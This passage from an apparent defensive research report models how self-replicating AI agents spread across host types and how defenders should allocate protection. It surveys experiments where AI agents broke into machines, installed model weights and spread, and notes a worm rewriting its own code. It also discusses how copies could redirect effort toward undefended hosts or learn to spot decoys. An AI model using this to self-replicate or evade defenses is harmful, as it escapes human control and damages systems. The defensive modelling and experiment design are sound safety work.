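Suppose the number of new copies depends only on the target, as in Chen and Ji's game between a scanning worm and a defender, so that a_ij = g_j for every parent i. Each cycle mean is then a geometric mean of some of the g_j, so it cannot exceed the largest g_j. The replicator reaches that maximum by having every copy attack the type with the largest g_j, so r = max_j g_j. With yields of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3, splitting effort evenly gives their average, 0.9, while the best response gives 1.3.

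The answer is similar when the yield is a parent factor times a target factor, a_ij = f_i g_j. A loop uses the parent factor and target factor of each type in it once, so the cycle mean is the geometric mean of the within-type products f_i g_i. Its maximum is r = max_i f_i g_i, which the replicator reaches by settling on the type with the largest product. If copies on every type used the same fixed effort shares, ρ would be the average of these products, weighted by the shares, instead of their maximum.

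Under the product rule, an outbreak can die out even if one copy can make many others. Suppose servers have f = 10 and g = 0.05, because they are productive but hard to break into, and devices have f = 0.2 and g = 4. One server copy can make 40 device copies, but each device copy can make only 0.01 server copies, so alternating between the two types gives a geometric mean of √0.4, or about 0.63, copies per step. The within-type products are 0.5 for servers and 0.8 for devices. The replicator therefore does best by staying on devices, but the outbreak still dies out because 0.8 is below 1.

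The earlier GPU-and-device table does not follow the product rule, which would make a_GD a_DG equal to a_GG a_DD. The first product is 2 and the second is 0.08. Each type of host is much better at producing copies on the other type than on its own, which is why a replicator gains by moving between them.

### A measured ρ below 1 is not an upper limit

In the GPU-and-device example, a defender who observed copies dividing their effort equally would estimate ρ at 0.95. That estimate would correctly describe an outbreak that was dying out, but it would not show that the copies could grow by 41 percent per generation if they chose different targets.

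If the copies try every target, the measured ρ bounds the best response, r. Manjegani and colleagues recall that a matrix's ordinary spectral radius is at least its largest cycle mean and at most n times that mean. When copies divide their effort evenly among n types, K is the table of yields divided by n, so r lies between the measured ρ and n times the measured ρ. With two types, a measured ρ of 0.95 is compatible with a best response of up to 1.91. This bound alone rules out growth only if the measured ρ is below 0.5 with two types or below 0.1 with ten.

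Uneven effort weakens the guarantee. If the smallest effort share is m, the same reasoning shows only that r is at most the measured ρ divided by m. If copies never try some target, m is zero and the reasoning gives no upper limit on r. For example, copies that attacked only GPU servers would have a ρ of 0.8, and their record would not show that a server copy could make four copies on devices.

A better approach is to estimate the yields a_ij by dividing each entry of K by the share of effort behind it, and then to compute r from them with Karp's method. This requires records of failed attacks as well as successful ones, because both use effort. Defenders would have to run their own tests on targets that the copies have not tried.

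A plan that is optimal for a fixed pattern of spread can also fail because ρ and r differ. In the example with servers and office machines, the best division of the budget brought ρ well below 1, but copies that moved back and forth between the two types would still grow in number, as they would under the other two plans.

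## Evidence that attackers and AI systems switch targets

The best response gives the fastest growth that a perfectly informed and flexible replicator could achieve. A real replicator would need three abilities to come close to it. The first is *range*, the ability to use many types of host. The second is *moving on*, where each copy drops a host that resists and tries another. The third is *redirection*, where the replicator puts a larger share of its effort into the types that defenders neglect. Only redirection changes how the replicator splits its effort in response to the defender's spending.

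A copy that moves on from hard targets can still spend most of its steps on defended hosts. Suppose it picks targets at random, half of them defended, and drops any target after 40 steps. If it takes an undefended host in 10 steps but fails after all 40 on a defended one, it spends 80 percent of its steps on defended hosts. These numbers are invented, but any rule that limits the time per host without affecting the choice of the next one tends to have the same effect. To redirect its effort to undefended hosts, a copy must recognize defended hosts and choose them less often.

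### AI systems can use many kinds of host

Early tests of self-replication gave mixed results. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reported that two AI systems could already copy themselves without human help. Black, Stickland and colleagues (2025) tested more of the process with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks. The tasks cover obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), installing them on new machines and staying there. The five leading models succeeded at many components but did not pose a credible threat of self-replication.

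In May 2026 Palisade Research, an American research organization, tested the process from break-in to working copy. An agent had to find a weakness in a machine, take it over, install a model and start it with the same software and instructions. Success rates varied widely:

| Model carrying out the attack | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
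| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | about 5% |

The two Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models have no access to theirs, so they installed Qwen weights instead, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains. Claude's 81 percent success rate therefore applies only to the first generation. The next generation would attack with Qwen's skill, so the long-run growth rate would depend on Qwen's success rate, not Claude's.

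Palisade also found that a successful copy could attack a new target and make further copies. But the test machines were deliberately vulnerable, with only four classes of weakness. The researchers also told the agents to replicate, so the tests measured their ability to do so, not their inclination. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said they worried less about AI escaping human control than about criminals using agents to automate known techniques. For defenders, the two dangers overlap, because a criminal could also tell an agent to replicate.

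In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, mainly study replication across different types of hardware. In their tests, a small model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. These ranged from small circuit boards and Apple computers to servers and specialized data-center chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. This is good evidence that a model can adapt to unfamiliar machines once it has access to them, but not that it could gain that access.

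Zhou and Freeman also tested whether AI models could spread across eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices on an isolated network. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rates GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful model in Palisade's tests.

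However, GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. It was far too large for the imitation devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a model with 8 billion parameters on each device. In the next-generation matrix, a copy on a server made seven or eight copies on devices, but the trials did not show that those copies could make more. If they could not, no cycle of copying would pass through the devices, and the copies on them would add nothing to long-run growth.

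Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can complete many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 at the task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Even then, replication on cheap devices would be slow. Zhou and Freeman ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. Based on the speeds they measured on such boxes, they estimate that setting up a model on a new host would take 28 to 51 hours for the 9-billion-parameter model and 71 to 150 hours for the larger one.

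Critics objected that the study's title overstated its results. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, believes the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency and that the setup was engineered to succeed. The imitation devices required no login, and Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success. Kurtzer is right that the experiments did not show a model copying itself from device to device, but a large model did install a smaller one on a series of machines without human help.

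Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, told Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that the break-in was trivial and that the result was "not full propagation." He expects that a real AI botnet (a network of hijacked machines) would put a small coordinating program on each device and have it take instructions from elsewhere. Guan and colleagues' worm, which uses shared GPU servers, already works in a similar way. The inability of small devices to run capable models is therefore an obstacle mainly for a replicator that needs every host to run the model.

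Guan and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that one system can spread through a mixed network. They released their worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that included Linux servers, Windows machines and small devices. It placed copies on an average of 20.4 machines, and its lines of copies reached five to six generations on average and seven at most. It also took over three additional machines whose weaknesses became public only after the model's training had ended, succeeding in 41 of 67 attempts.

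The worm's success rate in gaining full control of a machine ranged from 34 to 72 percent, depending on the class of weakness. These differences could make redirection valuable.

### Dropping a host that resists

The worm moved on from hosts that resisted because its designers had programmed it to. Each stage of an attack had a step limit. When a copy reached the limit while trying to enter a machine or gain full control of it, the software around the model sent the copy back to choose a different target.

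Guan and colleagues added a similar rule for approaches to a single machine, because their model otherwise kept trying approaches that could not work. The model was small enough to run on one GPU, and stronger models may be better at stopping in such cases. But this failure is a reason not to assume that an AI system will move on unless someone designed it to.

The worm also soon returned to difficult machines. When one copy failed, others tried again, each with a new line of reasoning. This persistence accounts for much of the worm's success, since only 44 percent of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. Easy machines fell after a few attempts, while difficult ones withstood many. Retrying makes sense on a network of 33 machines, because only the difficult ones remain once the easy ones are taken. When new targets are plentiful, as the best response assumes, a replicator would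 usually do better to leave difficult machines alone.

Other design choices affected where the worm's effort went. Copies reserved a target before attacking it, so that no two would work on the same machine. They also shared stolen passwords and told new copies which targets remained. A replicator could use the same channels to learn which host types defenders had neglected, but the published results do not show whether the worm did this.

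### No AI test has measured redirection

To measure redirection, researchers would have to change the defenses and see where the attacker's effort went. Guan and colleagues did not set out to do this. Every machine on their network had at least one weakness the worm could exploit, and none ran antivirus, a firewall or any other active defense. Some machines were harder to take over because the model lacked the skill, not because a defender had spent more on them. Palisade's tests and the GLM-5.2 trials likewise used machines that the researchers had made easy to enter.

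Zhou and Freeman predict that replicators would favor household devices. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* quotes their reason, that such devices are "cheap and typically poorly defended." The prediction is plausible, but poorly defended devices do not always provide much computing power. Zhou and Freeman estimate that a fleet the size of Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak, would give a replicator about as much computing power as 40 data-center GPUs. A replicator that needs computing power might therefore prefer one well-defended server to thousands of poorly defended TV boxes.

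The researchers found that copies of a model could leave notes for their successors, and that the successors then got better at setting up models on new machines. If notes can pass on lessons about hardware, they could also record which kinds of host are poorly defended, which would make the yields easier to learn.

### Hijackers and car thieves have changed targets

There is much more evidence about human attackers. The Mirai botnet of 2016 spread through routers and internet-connected cameras, which Bailey says researchers had not thought useful to an attacker. Mirai's operators had to do extra work for each new chip design, and he thinks the new element in an AI worm is that it automates this work. The case shows that attackers can find value in types of host that defenders have ignored, but it doesn't show that they moved there from better-defended ones.

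A clearer test came in January 1973, when the United States began screening airline passengers with metal detectors. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examines quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Its statistical model predicts the number of each kind of attack from the past numbers of every kind, and allows each new policy to raise or lower the predicted number. The model can therefore detect a policy's effect on attacks that the policy did not target.

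After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but other hostage-taking and assassinations rose. Fortifying embassies similarly led to fewer building seizures and more assassinations in the long run. But incidents against diplomats fell along with hijackings after the detectors were installed, so protecting one target can also reduce attacks on another.

This is evidence that attackers who could choose among several kinds of attack switched between them, but the detectors were not the only change. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, which closed a popular escape route. The study also has no comparison group of similar countries without detectors. The agreement may therefore explain part of the fall in hijackings, but it would not by itself explain the rise in other attacks unless attackers were substituting one kind for another.

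Car theft is a closer parallel to host types, because protected and unprotected cars stood on the same streets. Britain required steering locks on new cars from 1971, but not on cars already in use. Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues (1976) found in *Crime as Opportunity* that new cars made up about 21 percent of the cars stolen in London in 1969 and only 5 percent in 1973. Thieves turned to older cars, and total thefts did not fall. West Germany had required locks on both old and new cars in the 1960s, and thefts there dropped substantially. This is the best argument for protecting every host type, although steering locks were cheap enough for a government to require on every car, while security budgets are limited.

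Another antitheft device moved far less crime. Ford's Mexican dealers sold certain new models with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police recover stolen cars, in some states but not in others. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that theft of the protected cars fell by 48 percent. Additional thefts in states without the device replaced only 18 percent of the thefts it prevented. A defender who assumed that thieves would simply move elsewhere would have rejected a measure that reduced total theft.

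### Policing often prevents more crime than it moves

Criminologists call the movement of crime in response to prevention *displacement*. The opposite effect, *diffusion of benefits*, occurs when crime also falls at unprotected places or targets. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder to commit. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the observations and diffusion in 27 percent. In the 13 evaluations with enough data to compare the two, the amount of displaced crime was usually smaller than the reduction in the protected area.

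Reviews of extra policing in small high-crime areas reach a similar conclusion. Braga, Papachristos and Hureau (2014), in *The Effects of Hot Spots Policing on Crime*, found that 20 of 25 tests showed notable reductions in crime. The average reduction in the policed areas was 0.18 on a standardized scale where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect. Crime also fell in nearby areas, by 0.10 on average, whereas displacement would have increased it.

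One reason is that offenders may depend on a particular place. Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2006), in *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?*, studied police crackdowns on drug dealing and prostitution in two areas of Jersey City. They used thousands of 20-minute street observations, so their result did not depend on what people reported to the police. Crime did not simply move to neighboring blocks, which tended to improve as well. In interviews, offenders said it was hard to set up in a new area, where they might lack customers or run into other dealers.

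These findings may understate displacement, because most evaluations look only at nearby streets and the same kinds of crime. An offender who moved across the city or switched to another kind of crime would look like one who had stopped. Most evaluations are also small, so a modest increase in crime nearby is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

A much larger experiment in Bogotá did find displacement. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 high-crime streets to doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither for eight months. The direct effects on crime were modest and uncertain, and property crime in particular appeared to move to nearby streets. They could rule out a fall in total crime of more than 2 to 3 percent, but found suggestive evidence that homicides and rapes fell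 by 5 percent across the city.

Whether attackers switch targets may depend on their motive, which would explain the difference between property and violent crime in Bogotá. A thief can find money on the next street, but a person who attacks a particular enemy cannot substitute a stranger. A replicator whose only goal is more copies of itself is closer to the thief. It also doesn't need to travel, build up a clientele or contend with rival dealers, though it may still have to learn how to use an unfamiliar kind of machine.

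The evidence therefore supports the three parts of the premise to very different degrees:

| Evidence | Range | Moving on | Redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Supported, without active defenses | Supported, but built in | Not tested |
| Palisade Research | Supported for four classes of weakness | Not tested | Not tested |
| Zhou and Freeman | Supported for running models, not for breaking in | Not tested | Predicted, not tested |
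| Hijackers and car thieves | Supported | Supported | Supported, from partial to nearly complete |
| Policing studies | Varies with the crime | Often absent | Often absent, but likely for property crime in Bogotá |

The idea that AI systems would switch targets is still inferred from their range and from how people behave. Defenders have good reason to plan for it, but no one has yet measured how strong the effect would be.

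### An experiment that could measure redirection

An isolated experiment could supply that measurement. The following design is this report's own proposal. Researchers would build two types of simulated host, A and B, and protect them with artificial puzzles instead of real security flaws. They could then set the difficulty exactly, and agents would learn nothing they could use against real machines. Both types would be equally useful once captured. A new host would replace each captured one so that neither type ran out.

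The agents' instructions would be to make as many working copies as possible and would not mention defenses. Containment would have to be outside the machines the agents control, because Guan and colleagues saw their worm rewrite its own code after failed attempts.

Each run would begin with equal puzzles on both types. A random draw would then decide whether A or B got harder ones, and the researchers would record the share of all steps that the agents spent on each type, including steps in failed attempts. Redirection could be measured as

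R = (share of effort on A when B is defended) − (share of effort on A when A is defended)

R is 0 if the agents ignore the defenses and 1 if they switch completely. Because each type is the defended one in half the runs, a fixed preference for A or B cancels out. The random copy with a 40-step limit would score 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, even though it always moves on. A score between 0 and 1 would require a model of partial switching.

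Counting copies instead of effort would give a false positive for target switching. Suppose agents make 100 attempts on each of two host types, A and B, and 40 percent succeed, giving 40 new copies on each. If harder puzzles halve the success rate on A, the same attempts give 20 copies on A and 40 on B. The share of new copies on B rises from one-half to two-thirds, although no agent has changed its targets. If the agents also moved half of their attempts on A to B, they would make 10 copies on A and 60 on B.

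Two variations would help explain a positive result. One would remove any built-in rule about when to drop a target or how to choose the next, to test whether the model still redirects. The other would remove all connections from the undefended type of host to further hosts. Agents that simply look for the weakest host would still move to this type, but agents that follow the best response would avoid it because copies there would have no descendants.

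The experiment would need more runs than the worm study. If the effort share varies between runs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, detecting a 10-point difference with 80 percent probability takes about 36 runs with A defended and 36 with B defended. With 15 of each, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more. If they also swapped the harder puzzles from one type to the other partway through some runs, they would learn how many generations the copies take to respond and whether notes from earlier copies make later ones respond faster.

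## Committing to a defense that the attacker can observe

If replicators do redirect their effort, a defender needs an allocation that still works after they have reacted to it. Game theorists model this problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits first and the other observes that commitment before choosing. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender commits to a way of protecting several targets, and the attacker then strikes whichever target offers the most. Researchers developed these games mainly to protect airports, flights and other potential terrorist targets.

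### Two targets and one guard

In an invented case, an attacker gains 3 from a successful strike on target A and 2 from one on target B. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains and has one guard, who stops any attack on the target she is guarding. If she always stands at A, the attacker strikes B and gains 2, and if she always stands at B, the attacker strikes A and gains 3.

A random schedule is better because the attacker can learn the odds by watching but not where the guard will be on a particular day. If the guard is at A with probability 0.6 and at B with probability 0.4, the attacker expects 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from A and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 from B. Shifting time to either site would raise the attacker's expected gain at the other above 1.2.

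Dividing the guard's time equally would leave the attacker an expected gain of 1.5 at A. The best schedule therefore equalizes the attacker's remaining gain rather than the amount of protection. For a replicator, the equivalent of this gain is how much it can still spread despite the defenses.

### Which targets to leave open

*Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) extends this reasoning to many targets with an algorithm called ORIGAMI. The algorithm adds coverage to the most attractive target until the next one is equally attractive. It then adds coverage to both, keeping them equally attractive, until a third target matches them, and continues in this way until the coverage runs out.

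Suppose the defender also has a target C, worth 1. The steps are:

| Step | Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Coverage of C | Guards needed | Attacker's best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B matches A | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 2 |
| C matches A and B | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.17 | 1 |

One guard is enough for the second row but not the third. The algorithm divides the remaining 0.67 of the guard's time between A and B in the ratio 2 to 3, which keeps them equally attractive to the attacker and brings their coverage to 0.6 and 0.4, as before. C gets no protection, because an attacker who can expect 1.2 elsewhere has no reason to strike a target worth 1. With a second guard, the best coverage is 0.82 for A, 0.73 for B and 0.45 for C, and the attacker's expected gain falls to 0.55 at all three targets.

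In general, holding the attacker to an expected gain of x at a target requires coverage of

c = (u − x) / (u − g)

where u is the attacker's gain if the target is unguarded and g is the gain if it is guarded. The algorithm also stops when a target reaches full coverage. If the attacker could gain 1.5 even from a guarded A, no schedule could push the best gain below 1.5. A host type with a flaw that nobody can fix would set a similar floor under a replicator's growth.

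Kiekintveld and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the defender's best plan whenever covering a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The procedure is fast because it works with one probability per target instead of listing every possible assignment of guards to targets. With 10 guards and 100 targets, there are about 17 trillion possible assignments.

### Dividing a budget instead of a guard

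Unlike a single guard, a budget can be divided among all the targets, so the defender may not need to randomize. In *Colonel Blotto* games, two commanders simultaneously divide their forces among battlefields, and the solutions often involve complicated randomization. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, shows that the problem becomes simple when the defender must commit before the attacker chooses a site, and that the defender then always has a best allocation that doesn't require randomizing.

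This allocation makes the attacker's best payoff as small as possible, even when the two sides value the sites differently. If several sites are equally attractive, the attacker is assumed to strike the one that harms the defender least. This assumption favors the defender, but Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that the defender can generally adjust the plan slightly so that the attacker strictly prefers the outcome the defender wants.

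If a defender's only aim is to reduce a replicator's growth, their goals are already opposed. Powell's result becomes relevant when the defender cares more about some hosts than others, such as hospital computers more than household cameras.

Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, had earlier worked out the defender's best allocation in four settings:

- Protecting one site has no effect on any other.
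- The defender can also fund border defense, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect every site if they succeed.
- Part of the threat is not strategic, as when spending on public health protects against both bioterrorism and natural disease.
- The defender does not know which targets the attacker prefers.

All four have counterparts in defense against replicators.

### Measures that protect every host

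An attacker can avoid a well-guarded site by going elsewhere, but it can't avoid a measure that protects every site. If 10 guards cover 100 equally valuable targets, with each target guarded 10 percent of the time, an eleventh guard would reduce the attacker's expected gain by only 1.1 percent. Intelligence work that cost the same as one guard would be a better purchase if it stopped more than 1.1 percent of attacks before they reached any target. The advantage of shared measures grows with the number of targets that the defender would otherwise have to protect one by one.

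For a replicator, a shared measure could be tightening security around a model's weights or disrupting a communication channel that all copies use. Cutting off shared computing power could have a similar effect. For example, cleaning the hijacked GPU machines in Guan and colleagues' worm would also disable copies on other devices if they had no other GPU to use.

If a shared measure cuts every yield by the same fraction, it cuts the best-response growth rate by that fraction too, because the attacker can't avoid the cut by splitting effort differently. In the earlier example with GPU servers and small devices, the best loop multiplied the copies by 1.41 per generation. A 30 percent cut in every yield would reduce this to 0.99, just below the threshold.

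A measure that protects all host types can be worthwhile even if it seems weak. Suppose ten host types are equally attractive, yields depend only on the target, and one unit of defense halves the yield of a single type. Using that unit on one type achieves nothing, because copies attack the other nine. Spreading it over all ten lowers each yield by about 7 percent. A shared measure that requires one unit is therefore better if it cuts all yields by more than about 7 percent. However, a replicator that finds a way around the shared measure, such as a second communication channel, regains the full yield on every host type at once.

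### Attackers who do not react

Risk assessments often treat the chance of an attack on each site as fixed. In a 2006 working paper, *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run*, Powell argued that the US Department of Homeland Security's approach at the time did not treat terrorists as fully strategic and could seriously misallocate defenses.

In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) find that when chance determines where harm occurs, the best policy concentrates resources on the sites where they have the greatest impact, but when an adversary chooses, the best policy spreads them to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. Their calculation assumes that each unit of spending on a site has the same effect as the last.

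Real threats can mix random and strategic attacks, and even a modest share of strategic attacks can be enough to justify planning for them. Suppose that in the example with targets A and B, some attacks strike either target with equal probability, while the rest come from an attacker who knows the guard's schedule. Against random attacks alone, the guard should always stand at A, which leaves an average loss of 1 per attack instead of 1.2. But an informed attacker would then strike B and gain 2. Always guarding A is therefore better overall only if informed attackers account for less than one-fifth of attacks.

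In *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, Zhuang and Bier (2007) let the attacker choose how much effort to put into each target. More defense can discourage the attacker by making an attack less worthwhile, or lead the attacker to try harder to make up for the lower chance of success. The replicator model instead fixes each copy's total effort. That assumption would be too optimistic for a system that normally spends most of its time on other work and could devote more of it to copying.

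### When the defender does not know what the attacker wants

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models an attacker who sees the defenses but whose preferences the defender can only estimate. The best defense may still leave a target unprotected if it is worth much less than the others. A larger budget makes it more likely that every target gets some protection.

A defender can also do harm by strengthening a minor target so much that the attacker turns to a far more valuable one. Wasting the money would have been better, because the minor target would have continued to draw some attacks. Bier also imagines an expensive technology that makes buildings of more than 100 stories invulnerable. If attackers switched to 99-story buildings, the technology would benefit the owners of the tallest buildings but do little for society.

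Extra protection cannot backfire if the defender cares only about a replicator's growth, because lowering one yield never raises the mean of any loop. The best-response growth rate therefore either falls or stays the same. But if some hosts matter more to the defender than others, extra protection can make the outcome worse. For example, hardening household routers could push copies toward hospital computers, which might be worse even if the outbreak grew more slowly.

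### Commitment and simultaneous play often agree

When a defense is hard to observe or the attacker does not bother to look, the two sides in effect choose at the same time. The usual solution is then a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of plans in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. In the example with targets A and B, the defender still covers A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The attacker strikes A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, so the defender gains nothing by moving the guard.

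Korzhyk and colleagues prove that this agreement holds for a broad class of security games. In these games, the attacker strikes only one target, and a guard who can protect several targets on one tour can also protect any subset of them. Every best plan for a defender whom the attacker observes is then also an equilibrium plan when the attacker cannot observe, so the defender can choose such a plan without knowing whether the attacker is watching.

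The condition about tours fails for air marshals because they must fly complete round trips. To test how much this matters, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many combinations of guards, tours and attacks. When the attacker struck only one target, the best plan against an attacker who can observe it was not an equilibrium plan in fewer than 6 percent of games.

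Disagreement was much more common when the attacker could strike several targets at once, as a replicator does. In one of their examples, the attacker strikes two of three targets and the defender has one guard. The defender loses 11 if the first target is struck while unguarded and 10 if it is struck while guarded. For each of the other two, she loses 3 if it is struck while unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. If the attacker is watching, the guard should spend two-thirds of her time at the first target, because this deters the attacker from striking it. If the attacker is not watching, the guard cannot deter the attack, so she should divide her time between the other two targets.

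The two sides in this example value the targets differently. When their interests are exactly opposed and each has finitely many options, the order of play makes no difference, however many targets the attacker can strike. The replicator and the defender have opposed interests in ρ, but ρ is not a simple average over random choices, so showing that the order makes no difference there requires a separate minimax theorem for matrices.

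### Hiding or randomizing a defense

Bier shows that the defender in her model does at least as well by announcing her plans as by keeping them secret, since the defender could always announce the plan she would have used in secret. An announcement can also steer the attacker away from the most valuable targets.

The result depends on diminishing returns and on money that the defender can divide freely. Bier notes that air marshals are different, because the defender cannot split one marshal between flights. If there are too few for every flight, they are more useful when the defender keeps secret which flights have one. In the example with targets A and B, an attacker who could see where the guard stood each morning would gain at least 2 instead of 1.2.

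For most spending against replicators, random protection is worse than even protection within a host type. Suppose each unit of defense halves the spread to a machine. One unit on every machine leaves 50 percent of the spread, while putting two units on a random half of the machines and none on the rest leaves an average of 62.5 percent. If copies can tell which machines are unprotected, they can attack only those, and the defense won't reduce their spread while such machines remain plentiful. Randomization is more useful for resources that can't be divided, such as a team of investigators who can examine only one network at a time.

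Secrecy can still help when the attacker is unsure what each target contains. Bier gives the example of *honeypots*, decoy machines that appear to hold something valuable. If decoys absorbed 30 percent of every copy's effort on every host type, they would cut all yields by 30 percent, the same reduction that brought the GPU-and-device loop below the threshold. The benefit would shrink as copies learned to recognize decoys, and it would shrink faster if they shared what they learned.

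A replicator that tries thousands of machines will also learn from its failures which types are well defended, even if no one announces it. Hiding an allocation would then delay the replicator's best response but not prevent it. Bier observes that attackers may not see the defenses of a short-lived event in time to change their plans. The same would be true of an outbreak that defenders contained within a few generations.

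### Moving defenses faster than copies move

A defender who can see where copies are going might try to move defenses there before they arrive. Planners already have a reason to move guards when the value of targets changes over time. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2015) study this problem in *Computing Optimal Mixed Strategies for Security Games with Dynamic Payoffs*, with examples such as tourist sites that are busier at some hours than at others. With a replicator, the reason to move defenses would be the attacker's own movements.

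In an example derived for this problem, each copy can make 1.5 new copies on either of two host types. The defender has one unit of budget, and spending all of it on one type halves that type's yield. Splitting the unit evenly leaves a yield of 1.06 on both types, so the number of copies still grows.

If all copies attack the same type in each generation, the defender can try to move the whole unit there before they arrive. The yield is 0.75 if she chooses the right type and 1.5 if she chooses the wrong one. These yields multiply across generations, so the outbreak shrinks in the long run if she is right more than 58.5 percent of the time. A fast defender can therefore stop an outbreak that a fixed allocation could not.

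The replicator can defeat this strategy by dividing its effort equally between the types. If the defender then puts the whole unit on either type, the population grows by a factor of 1.125 per generation, the average of 0.75 and 1.5. Returning to the even split lowers this to 1.06. No other allocation does better against divided effort, so in this example reallocating quickly helps the defender only against a replicator that concentrates on one host type at a time.

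### Attackers who change course during an attack

In a standard security game, the attacker makes a single choice. Tan, Chin and Ling (2026), in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, study an attacker who can reconsider after every success or failure. Their *attack graph* maps the routes to a final target, and each step requires the attacker to defeat a control, such as a firewall or login.

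Every attempt on a control takes time and may fail. The chance of success never rises after a failure, and after a set number of failures the control locks the attacker out. The defender decides in advance how long an attempt on each control will take. The total is fixed because delays also burden legitimate users. The attacker wants to reach the target quickly, so success after time T is worth e^(−λT), where λ measures how much delay reduces its value.

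The attacker can switch routes after any result, so the number of possible plans is enormous. Tan and colleagues prove that a simple rule is still optimal on graphs built by joining parts end to end or side by side. The attacker scores each available control and tries the one with the highest score. The score extends the *Gittins index*, a classic rule for deciding which of several uncertain options to try next. A computer can calculate these scores efficiently, and the defender can use the attacker's best response to improve the delays step by step.

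One of their examples shows why the score must account for later steps. A slow route has a single control, which the attacker always gets past in 2.5 units of time. A second route starts with a control that takes 1 unit and opens 20 alternatives, each of which takes 0.1 units and works 10 percent of the time. With λ = 1, an attacker who starts on the second route and keeps the slow one in reserve has an expected payoff of 0.177, compared with 0.082 for the slow route alone. But an attacker who treated the 20 alternatives as separate routes, each with its own first step, would choose the slow one.

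The model also shows that abandoning hosts that resist can be part of an attacker's optimal plan, not just a time limit added by a designer. Tan and colleagues warn that a defender who assumes the attacker follows cruder rules may allocate defenses poorly. However, their attack ends when it reaches one target, and success along the way never creates a second attacker.

### Security games in the field

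Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a Stackelberg program called ARMOR since 2007 to schedule road checkpoints and patrols with bomb-sniffing dogs. The US Federal Air Marshal Service adopted a related program, IRIS, to assign marshals to flights. Korzhyk and colleagues report that the Transportation Security Administration was also testing a system called GUARDS for possible use at more than 400 airports, and that developers were working on a program for Coast Guard patrols of ports.

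The early systems could handle only small problems. The Los Angeles problem had only about 800 possible assignments of dogs to terminals, according to Kiekintveld and colleagues. *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017) argues for approximate methods, noting that the best exact method for scheduling air marshals could handle 200 flights, while about 3,500 international flights left the United States each day. The best method for planning passenger screening could handle 110 flights an hour, half the number that could leave Atlanta's airport.

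These deployments show that security agencies can use randomized schedules. They are weaker evidence that the schedules prevent attacks, because terrorist attacks on airports and flights are so rare that comparing their number before and after would not be very informative. A defender against replicators would probably have fewer host types than an airline has flights, so computation would be a smaller obstacle than measuring the yields.

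### A lost target and a growing outbreak

Replicators choose targets much as the attackers in these games do, going where the most remains after defense. In both cases, extra protection for an unattractive target is wasted, and it makes sense to stop adding protection to the most attractive target alone once another is equally attractive.

A defender who neglects target C in the guard example can lose at most 1, because the attacker can take it only once. Losses have no such limit on a neglected host type where each copy makes an average of 1.2 others, as long as machines remain plentiful. One copy there has an average of 6 descendants in the tenth generation, 38 in the twentieth and about 9,100 in the fiftieth. If each copy made an average of only 0.9 others, the whole line would average just 10 copies, counting the first. A difference of 0.3 between two target values would matter little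 in a standard security game, but here it determines whether the outbreak can keep growing.

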